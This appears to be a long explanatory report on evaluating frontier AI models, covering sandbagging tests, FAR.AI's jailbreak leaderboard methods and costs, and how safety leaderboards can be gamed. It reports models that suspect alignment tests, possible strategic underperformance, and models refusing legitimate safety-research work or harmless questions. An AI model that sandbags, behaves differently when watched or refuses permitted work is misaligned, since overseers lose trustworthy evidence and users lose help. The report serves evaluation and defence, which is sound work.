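Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when given reason to think a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But OpenAI adds that in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The model may have answered honestly because it suspected a test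 of its honesty, so the result is weaker evidence than the near-perfect scores suggest.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. However, the checklist depends on the developer answering accurately and fully, and the review could miss sandbagging because models often leave important things out of their written reasoning, as UK AISI's cheating study shows.

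Another approach is to make the test resemble ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but the models frequently refused to do the work. A refusal doesn't show whether a model would sabotage a task it accepted, so evaluators need to report refusals separately instead of counting them as good behaviour.

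Contamination is a more familiar problem: the questions or answers may have been in a model's training data, or the model may find them online during the test. Private questions like SecureBio's help, and OpenAI suggests also checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. For the claim about novices, contamination matters less than sandbagging, because contamination would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

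### What a report must state

Readers can't judge any of this from a score alone. The table lists the information they need, with METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as an example.

| Item | What to state | GPT-5.6 Sol summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the test should show, and the threshold set beforehand | Whether the model could fully automate AI research or cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold |
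| Access | Model versions, internal information, means of access | Final version, a "railfree" version and raw chain of thought, all by API |
| Time | Working days and request limits | Not given |
| Set-up | Tasks, harness, tools, budget, number of attempts | Tasks and harness named, but no budget |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, and the effect of judgement calls | Three estimates, depending on how METR counted cheating |
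| Redactions | What the developer could cut, and whether it affected the conclusions | OpenAI had to approve the text; METR changed no conclusions |
| Not tested | Risks and conditions left out | Focused on capability more than alignment |

In its summary, METR covers uncertainty and its own lack of independence well, stating that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. But it leaves out the time and budget, a more serious gap than it may seem because a larger budget changed UK AISI's results so much.

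OpenAI's list of what reports should include covers the claim, the tasks, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as cheating. It omits who paid the evaluator, how many days the evaluator had access, and what the developer removed. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, deals with the evaluator's independence. A good report needs the information from both, so that readers can judge whether the test could have found bad news and whether the evaluator was free to report it.

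Evaluators should also say who the test was meant to represent, such as a typical user or a skilled attacker, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* points out. When evaluators change their methods, they need to say so and retest older models where possible. METR retested 14 of 33 models for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It could not put all the others on the new scale because some were no longer available.

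In the laboratory example, the evaluator might report that access to the unrestricted model changed novices' success rate on a harmless stand-in task by between −4 and +24 percentage points, compared with the internet alone. That range includes values above and below the 10-point threshold for "little help", so the 100-person study neither supports nor refutes the developer's claim. The developer could then pay for a larger study or rely on its safeguards, but it could not cite this study as evidence that the model is harmless.

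## Building a public leaderboard of misuse safeguards

To publish a ranking, an evaluator has to apply the same care over thresholds and error rates to several companies' products at once. Until recently, nobody had done this systematically for safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), developers have usually compared each model's safeguards with its predecessor's. This shows whether a company has improved, but not whether it protects its models better than its competitors do.

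The nonprofit FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against the flagship models of four American companies. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five risk areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-made attacks | Published cost of finding one |
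|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

### The requests and the attacks

FAR.AI wrote 360 requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half the requests ask for specific technical information without giving a reason, and half state a harmful purpose. An attack that worked on every technical request would still have to work on half of the requests with a stated harmful purpose to reach 75% overall.

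Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, explained why the areas are separate in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. People who write ransomware rarely also build bombs, so an attack that works in only one area can still do a lot of harm.

Two outside specialists rated each technical request. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate questions overlap more. As a further check, FAR.AI prompted the four models to classify each request as harmful or not. It recorded "harmful" in all but one of 1,440 cases, but it counted refusals to answer as "harmful", which weakens the evidence.

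FAR.AI also sent each request to each model ten times without any attack. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude to none. Any ranking of safeguards needs such a baseline, because otherwise harmful answers that the model would have given anyway are counted as successful attacks.

The attacks combine 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced tester put together another 500. The random sample shows how common the weaknesses are, and comparing it with the expert's attacks shows how much skill adds. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%.

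Both sets of attacks did best against the same models in the same risk areas. An evaluator with little money could therefore rank models by random search alone, though the results would greatly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do. The expert counts depend on one person's habits, so a second expert might have produced quite different numbers.

FAR.AI describes the test conditions as identical, which is nearly right. It screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two models at a high one. Models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, so the medium setting should have made Fable and Sol easier to jailbreak, yet both resisted every attack. FAR.AI also set different limits on answer length, but fewer than 0.1% of answers showed signs of being cut short under the lowest limit, which it used for Gemini.

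### Testing in three stages

Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests against four models would take 2.16 million responses. FAR.AI avoided generating most of these by dropping weak attacks early. It judged each attack separately for each model and risk area.

1. It tried every attack on 8 requests in each area, and kept those that worked on at least 4.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests in that area, and kept those that worked on at least half.
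3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the area. An attack that worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage needs 1,500 × 40 × 4 = 240,000 responses, a ninth of the full number. FAR.AI then needed at most 96 more responses for each combination of attack, model and area that passed this stage. Almost no attacks pass it against a model that stops nearly everything, so the best-protected models need the fewest responses.

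The saving slightly reduces accuracy. An attack that works exactly 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so FAR.AI will have lost roughly 3% of such attacks there. In the last stage, the same borderline attack has only about an even chance of reaching 54 out of 72, so a second run would give somewhat different counts.

### Grading the answers

FAR.AI had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini grade the answers because there were hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to read. The grader gave each answer three scores from 0 to 1, for how far it complied with the request, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and how many items it covered from a list of harmful content. An attack counted as successful if the answer scored at least 0.75 on the first two and at least 0.5 on the third. Gleave says the extra checks are necessary because some models now respond to a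 dangerous question with only the safe part of the answer. A grader that checked only for refusals would count such an answer as a successful attack.

To check the grader, five members of FAR.AI's testing team labelled 600 answers by hand. A second person labelled a fifth of them independently, and the two usually agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The final comparison looked like this:

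| | Grader said success | Grader said failure |
|---|---|---|
| People said success | 188 | 58 |
| People said failure | 8 | 346 |

The grader agreed with people on 534 of the 600 answers, or 89.0%. It wrongly accepted 8 of the 354 failures, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of the 246 successes, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. These rates were 2.9% and 28.5% before reviewers rechecked the 84 original disagreements. The reviewers, who did not know what the grader or the first person had decided, sided with the grader on 18. They did not recheck the answers on which the grader and the first person had agreed, so any mistakes the two shared remain uncorrected.

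The false positives hardly affect the ranking. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of failures, or even the 7.6% it accepted in chemistry, a useless attack will almost never be credited with 54 successes out of 72.

The false negatives matter more, because they make the published counts too low. If the grader missed 23.6% of successes for every attack, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%. That estimate is probably too high, because the grader rejected about half the sampled Grok and Gemini answers, and it rejects far fewer for an attack near the 75% line. Of the 206 rejected answers in the sample, 58 were really successes. If the same share of rejections is wrong for an attack near the line, a score of 75% means a true rate of about 80%. The real bar was therefore somewhere between 80% and 98%, stricter than the published 75%.

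The grader's errors matter most in biology, where it missed a third of the real successes and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in any of the four models. The misses can't have been spread evenly, because even a perfect attack would then score only about 67% and fail, and ten attacks did pass in biology against Grok 4.3, the previous version. Independent evidence also indicates that biology is better defended. With no attack applied, Gemini's outer filters stopped at least 97% of biology requests before the model could answer, and no more than 3% in any other area. The finding of zero is therefore believable, but less certain than the zeros for Claude and GPT in hacking, where the grader missed only 11%.

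Errors of this size don't cast doubt on the order of the bottom two models, because the grader missed similar shares of their successes, 24.7% for Gemini and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. Whether they affect the order of the top two is harder to judge. FAR.AI checked 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are older than the ranked models, and found no real successes, so nobody knows how many the grader would miss. An evaluator copying this design should have people read the answers from the strongest models that came closest to passing, since a random sample will contain almost only refusals. It should also add a grader from a company outside the ranking, because here an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's own product.

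### From success counts to prices

Of 1,000 random attacks on Grok, 63 succeeded, so an attacker would need about 16 attempts for each success (1,000 ÷ 63), compared with about 56 for Gemini. Sampling error is too small to reverse this order, because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap: they run from about 50 to 80 successes for Grok and from 11 to 28 for Gemini.

No attack succeeded in 1,000 attempts against either Claude or GPT, so the 95% upper limit on the true success rate for each is about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. An attacker would therefore need to try at least 330 or so candidates on average to find one that works. This limit applies only to random combinations of FAR.AI's own building blocks.

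The prices of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini are FAR.AI's spending on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each price by that number gives totals of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, or about $4 and $5 per candidate. A universal jailbreak therefore cost more for Gemini mainly because fewer candidates succeeded.

This simple average doesn't quite show what one attacker would pay. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, has to make sure that it works reliably, and gains little from finding ten versions of the same idea. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore calculate a corrected cost:

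cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per confirmed success × correction for duplicates

- **Attempts per candidate.** The imagined attacker first tries each candidate 8 times and goes on to 103 attempts only if at least half of those work. The figure of 103 comes from a standard formula for telling a 75% success rate from an 85% one. If a tenth of candidates pass the first check, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts instead of 103.
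- **Candidates per confirmed success.** Each candidate gets a weight equal to its chance of passing both checks. The number of candidates divided by the sum of these weights shows how many the attacker would expect to try.
- **Duplicates.** Two successful attacks that share most of their building blocks count as little more than one. The more the successes resemble each other, the higher the estimated cost.

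If no attack succeeds, the weights add up to zero and the cost becomes infinite. The researchers then replace the sum with 3, for the same reason as in the 0.3% calculation, and report the resulting cost as a minimum. The table gives results for an attacker who uses the first check and one who skips it.

| Risk area | Grok 4.5, with first check | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with first check | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
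|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Hacking | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are listed at "over $14,200" in every area. This is the same lower bound for both models, so readers can't tell from it which is better protected.

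The order of the models never changed when the researchers varied the assumptions one at a time, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) compares the $14,200 minimum from the corrected method with the $58 simple average. When both figures come from the corrected method, the minimum is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost and 24 to 46 times Gemini's, depending on the area. For an attacker who skips the first check, it is only 15 to 20 times Grok's and about 2 to 7 times Gemini's.

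The minimum is also oddly the same with and without the first check, even though that check cut the other estimates by a factor of 5 to 11. By the appendix's own formula, an attacker who can drop a bad candidate after 8 attempts should face a lower minimum, so $14,200 is probably too high for that attacker. The true cost could still be far higher, because FAR.AI found nothing. The counts are better evidence of the gap than the prices. The expert's 500 attacks produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok, 231 for Gemini and none for the other two.

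Prices for single areas are even less reliable. The launch announcement lists hacking as Grok's cheapest area, at $24 on the simple average, but on the corrected method hacking costs the most of the four areas where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area. FAR.AI's own results contradict this, since an attack needs to succeed in only one area to count, and none succeeded against Grok 4.5 in biology.

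### What the prices do not mean

The prices cover only the fees for using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and the skill to run it. They leave out the cost of replacing accounts that a company closes and the cost of carrying out an actual attack. Nobody offers jailbreaks at these prices, which Timm and colleagues regard as a relative measure of difficulty for anyone without the toolkit.

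The prices also don't measure how useful the answers would be. The labellers were experts in testing AI who judged whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to check, but didn't check it themselves. One study that Gleave mentions found that jailbreaking could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, while later work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as highly capable in both hacking and biology, so a single jailbreak of it could be more serious than several of a weaker model.

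A price of "over $14,000" does not mean that Claude and GPT are secure. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach after each refusal, because they cost too much to run on this scale. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at UK AISI found one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Gleave estimates that finding a universal jailbreak in the leading models takes weeks of expert work.

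Adaptive attacks might also change how models rank. When Cisco tested 15 models, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but best against attackers who adapted, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

The leaderboard's most important omission is a test of harmless requests. Claude's outer filters blocked all 360 harmful requests before the model could answer, which is impressive unless they also block a lot of ordinary science. Gleave recalls that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classed the question as biology and passed him to a less capable model. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, and the leaderboard doesn't measure it. Adding a few hundred harmless questions from each area would cost little compared with the rest of the test.

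### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the ranking with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily found attack of the listed kinds from reliably extracting practical help with the weapons or hacking covered by the test. FAR.AI chose attacks that other developers already stop with publicly described methods, so a company that fails can't easily argue that the problem is unsolved.

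The standard is only a minimum, since a model can pass by withstanding one set of fairly simple attacks. A model that fails has a weakness the company could have prevented. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when buying AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. The second use suits the standard better, because a buyer might wrongly take a pass to mean that a model is safe.

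A shared standard would also help outside testers when they report jailbreaks. Gleave says one developer may treat a finding as an emergency while another says the same kind of finding is not on its roadmap. But FAR.AI currently chooses the attacks, sets the pass mark, runs the test and publishes the ranking. It also tests unreleased models for many frontier developers, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Readers of the ranking should be able to see which of the four companies FAR.AI does this testing for, and on what terms.

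### Telling the companies first

Before publication, FAR.AI sent all four companies the full report so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. It also gave the affected companies complete transcripts of successful attacks. The public version leaves out operational details, but governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

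The companies had little time to act on the results before publication. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and published on 29 July, which gave SpaceXAI at most 16 days. In computer security, researchers traditionally wait a few months before publishing. A shorter period is easier to justify here because the public report contains counts and prices instead of working attacks, but attackers can still use it to choose which products to try first.

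Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He said the company tests its models extensively and uses several layers of protection. SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

Shah is right that FAR.AI counted jailbreaks without weighing how much each would help an attacker, but this doesn't explain why two competitors had none, or why 231 of the expert's 500 attacks worked on Gemini. Google could respond more fully by choosing a sample of those attacks and having an independent specialist rate Gemini's answers.

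The low-ranked companies have also made it hard to report such problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme and directs people to feedback buttons in the product, which don't confirm that anyone has read the report. SpaceXAI asks for reports by email, but when Barton-Cooper sent it evidence of a universal jailbreak involving a chemical weapon in October 2025, the only response was an automated reply.

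### Keeping the ranking current

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. By December all four companies had newer models, including Gemini 4 and Grok 4.7, which appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, so a buyer choosing between them can't assume the July order still holds. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology under the expert's attacks had fallen from ten to none, while the other areas were about the same or worse.

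At least one other test supports the July results at the two extremes. The security vendor F5's index, *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

Future versions could account for how serious each jailbreak is. FAR.AI plans to add tests of what jailbroken models can actually do. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include three of the ranked companies, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks used for hacking and is taking comments until 21 December. It gives each jailbreak 0 to 3 points for the ability an attacker gains, the range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to find and to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The ability gained counts most, and FAR.AI's first version leaves it out.

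FAR.AI also plans a section for open-weight models. Gleave says his team tests every frontier open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. These models would probably all fail the current test, so FAR.AI is working on a separate standard for them. That standard can't rely on outer filters like Claude's, since users can switch them off.

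## How leaderboards mislead, and what guards against it

FAR.AI's leaderboard is one of several public safety rankings, which measure different things. MLCommons's AILuminate grades chat systems on how often they give harmful answers. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averages five existing tests into one score. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* counts the serious violations in each model's answers to 1,000 hostile prompts. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* gives the results of a contest in which people attacked AI agents for prize money. F5, which sells security products, runs an index of resistance to common attacks, described in *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025).

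| Ranking | Measure | Test items | Which models appear | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, by MLCommons | Harmful answers in 12 hazard categories, compared with reference models | 12,000 public and 12,000 hidden prompts per language | Public systems; developers can ask for a test | Named results are stale; jailbreak test is an anonymous draft |
| HELM Safety, from Stanford | Average of five tests, including one for needless refusals | All public | Chosen by the researchers | Stale; no new results since June |
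| Adversarial Robustness, by Scale AI | Serious violations per 1,000 prompts | Hidden | No stated rule | Stale; retired in January 2025 |
| Agent Red-Teaming, by Gray Swan | Share of attackers' chats that succeeded | Contestants' own attacks | 22 models, seven under code names | Stale; newest named model is from April 2025 |
| CASI, by F5 | Resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks, weighted by difficulty and impact | F5's own library, with over 10,000 new prompts a month | Popular models and those F5's customers use | Current |

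According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers now maintain HELM and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the AILuminate results that name models cover ones such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, which few buyers would consider today. That leaves F5's as the only current ranking of the five, and F5 sells protection against the weaknesses it measures. F5 has no obvious reason to favour one developer over another, but it benefits when businesses worry about models in general.

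AILuminate's grades are easy to misread. "Good" means a system gave 0.5 to 1.5 times as many harmful answers as small open models did. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, that range is 7.7% to 23.1% of answers. None of the 39 systems scored above "Good" under attack, and 35 got a lower grade than without attacks. MLCommons warns that its automatic grader makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

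### Publishing the best of many attempts

The best-documented case of selective testing comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a leaderboard that doesn't measure safety. It shows people two anonymous answers to their question and turns their votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images.

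To see how much luck alone could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulation results are inconsistent. In the main text, testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, but in a summary, testing only ten raises it by about 100.

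LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. By its own analysis, 50 private tests add only about 11 points once a model has 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new users vote. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and said that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for.

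The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the gain from picking the best of many scores depends on how noisy each score is. The identical copies had margins of roughly ±20 points. If a company tested 27 of them, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a margin of about ±10, as expected with more votes. LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the error, but a launch may get most of its publicity before those votes come in.

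Private testing can also help a company find and release the best version of its model, which is good for users. But the leaderboard score misleads them if the company releases a different version from the one scored. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had a stake in the argument. Their experiment with identical copies is still persuasive because LMArena disputes only how to interpret it. A safety leaderboard would have the same problem if developers could privately try 20 filter settings and publish the best result. Gray Swan's seven code names raise a similar doubt, since readers can't tell which of those models were released to the public.

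### Training on the test

Anyone can train a model on HELM's questions, because they are all public. Singh and colleagues tested how much this kind of training can help by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI grades ArenaHard, whereas people vote on the live leaderboard. That limits what the experiment shows about Arena, but it is good evidence that a model can improve a lot on one test without improving much elsewhere. Similarly, a model trained to refuse a safety test's exact questions might still answer the same requests when they are worded differently.

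Hiding the questions helps only partly. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that an evaluator using an API has to send every question to the developer, who could store it and train on it later.

In an August 2026 pilot meant to close this gap, Google DeepMind (2026) let outsiders test a Gemini Flash-Lite model inside the kind of sealed enclave described earlier. AVERI used unpublished AILuminate prompts, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run. This was a single pilot on a small model, but it shows that a developer can host a test without seeing the questions.

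Hidden questions create a different problem, because outsiders can't check their quality. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private but publishing the test's design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. AILuminate comes closest to this among the five rankings, since its public practice prompts give outsiders an idea of the hidden ones.

### Safety scores that track general ability

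In 2024 Ren and colleagues described a problem they called "safetywashing". *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that a model's general ability and size often explain a high safety score better than deliberate safety work. A company could then present each more powerful model as safer. Cisco (2026), which runs its own security ranking, also cites research linking many safety benchmarks to capability.

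Such scores may be accurate, since a more able model may be better at recognising a disguised request. But its answers will also be more useful to an attacker who gets past the safeguards, so a higher score doesn't always mean less danger.

An operator can check for this by calculating the correlation between safety and ability scores across models. In the November top ten of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the correlation between security and performance is about −0.4. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 98.00 for security and 23.2% for performance, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.00 and 57.6%. F5's index therefore doesn't seem to simply reward ability, though ten models chosen for their high security scores are too few to be sure.

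General benchmarks are even less suitable as evidence of safety. Prandi and colleagues used AI to sort 194,955 questions from six of them into the EU's risk categories. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None concerned escaping human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. Most of the six benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning, and other tests may cover these dangers, but a developer can't use familiar benchmarks as a substitute for such tests.

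### One average and two different winners

Suppose a leaderboard sends two models 200 harmful requests in each of three areas and reports the share they block.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 98% | 80% |
| Hacking | 70% | 92% |
| Fraud | 84% | 86% |
| **Average with equal weights** | **84.0%** | **86.0%** |
| **Average with biology counted twice** | **87.5%** | **84.5%** |

Model B wins if all three areas count equally, and Model A wins if biology counts twice. Either choice of weights is defensible, but the operator should make it before seeing the results. Model B also lets through one in five harmful biology requests, which its average of 86% doesn't show.

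Neither average puts the models in a reliable order. With equal weights, Model B leads by 2 points, but the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 3.9 points. Model B's true lead could be as large as 5.9 points, or Model A could really be ahead by 1.9. Model A's 3-point lead with the other weights is also within the margin. The operator would need about 770 requests per area to reduce the margin on the equally weighted gap to 2 points. In biology alone, however, Model A leads by 18 points with a margin of about 6. The separate scores therefore support a firm conclusion where the averages don't. (These margins assume independent requests. Many near-identical requests would make them wider, and a paired comparison on the same requests could make them narrower.)

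Real rankings have the same problem. Scale's top model had 8 serious violations, with a margin of ±8, and the sixth-placed model had 20 ±11, so the order of the first six could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o, with 67 ±17, did clearly worse than all of them. To its credit, Scale publishes these margins. F5 does not, although its third, fourth and fifth places in November were only 0.26 points apart.

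The ranking can also depend on whether the test includes attacks. Without them, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 on HarmBench, one of HELM Safety's five tests, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.849. When Kaiyom and colleagues added an automated attack, Haiku fell to 0.625 and GPT-4o mini only to 0.765. A low average rate of successful attacks can be misleading too. Attackers succeeded in 1.45% of chats with the model Gray Swan ranked highest and 6.48% of chats with the one it ranked lowest, but in the contest's final round, at least one person got each of the 22 models to do everything on that round's list of forbidden behaviours.

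A leaderboard can use a formula that penalizes uneven scores instead of a simple average. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) ranks models by their distance from perfect scores in both safety and ability. A model with 90% for one and 50% for the other has the same simple average as a model with 70% for both, but this formula gives the first about 64% and the second 70%. Even so, the top-ranked model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did poorly on one safety task. For weapons safeguards, requiring a minimum score in each area makes more sense, because good protection against fraud doesn't make up for weak protection in biology.

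### Scoring well by refusing

AILuminate counts only harmful answers, so a product that refused every request would earn "Excellent", a grade no real system has achieved in the published English results. HELM guards against this with XSTest, which has 450 prompts, including harmless questions that sound dangerous. But XSTest makes up only a fifth of HELM's average, so a model can offset needless refusals with good results on the other tests. Gray Swan paid $500 to each of the 20 contestants who found the most unjustified refusals, but left those refusals out of its ranking of models.

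A better leaderboard would show the share of harmless requests answered beside the share of harmful ones blocked for each risk area. It would also leave out of the ranking any product below a set level of helpfulness.

Refusals can also distort the grading. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an automatic grader on one difficult set of answers, it failed to judge 27% of them, mostly because it refused. Dropping those answers would remove many of the most harmful ones and make the tested model look safer than it was.

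### Rules for a more reliable ranking

A good leaderboard needs fixed rules on who may submit a model, how often, and whether they can withdraw it. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* shows how Arena has tightened its rules since 2025. A company that wants a score at launch must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and scores from private testing stay "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that it quietly dropped 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

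Arena still lets developers test several versions privately and doesn't publish all their scores. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. For a misuse ranking, a simpler rule would be to test each public release once, through an ordinary account, and publish the result whatever it is. Developers could still use practice questions as often as they liked.

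Operators should also replace their questions regularly. Li and colleagues planned to choose a new selection every quarter and release the old one, which would let outsiders check past results. But much of their material came from existing datasets, so a developer may already have trained on it. New questions also make scores harder to compare over time. Keeping some hidden questions for two rounds and retesting a few older models on the new questions would help. Somebody also needs to check the questions, because a review cited by Stanford HAI (2026) found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks at rates from 2% to 42%.

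Results should come with 95% intervals, and models that the data can't separate should share a rank. This would make announcements less exciting, but it would remove much of the reward for chasing tiny gains.

Finally, every result and every test needs a retirement date. A result might expire when the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or after six months if nobody can tell whether they changed. A test should retire once the best models all score near the top. Stanford AIMS lists four of HELM Safety's five parts as saturated: *HarmBench*, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*. Scale's "Deprecated" label is a good way to warn readers without deleting the record.

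### Naming the weakest model

A misuse ranking that helps customers avoid the weakest product also helps attackers find it. Scale published each model's name and total, but told only the developers which kinds of attack worked against their models. MLCommons also keeps its attacks secret, and it left model names out of its draft jailbreak results, though mainly because the test was unfinished.

Kaiyom and colleagues argue for public reporting. They complained that UK AISI published results for five models in 2024 without naming them, which made the results hard for the public to interpret. A buyer who learns that 35 of 39 anonymous systems got worse grades under attack knows the problem is common but not which systems to avoid, and no particular company comes under pressure to fix its product.

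A skilled attacker probably gains little from knowing which model ranks lowest. Universal jailbreaks of the model FAR.AI ranked lowest were cheap enough to find that someone with the right tools could afford to try several products. A less skilled attacker might save some time by starting with the weakest. Reporting flaws confidentially avoids giving attackers this help, but it depends on the company acting on the report. The company may not do so, as the automated reply FAR.AI received from SpaceXAI shows. There is little direct evidence on how often attackers use rankings or how much rankings improve safeguards.

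On balance, evaluators should give companies a fixed period to fix what they can, then name the models but keep the working attacks private. It is harder to decide whether to publish separate scores for each risk area, because they show attackers where each product is weakest. For biological and chemical weapons, an operator could publish only whether a product meets a set standard and give the exact score to the developer and the government.

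Public rankings also give companies much more reason to train for the test than confidential results do. To detect this, an evaluator could run a second, unannounced test with new questions and compare the results with the published ranking. If a model did much worse the second time, the evaluator could withdraw its rank and explain why without revealing the questions.

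## What governments test, require and certify

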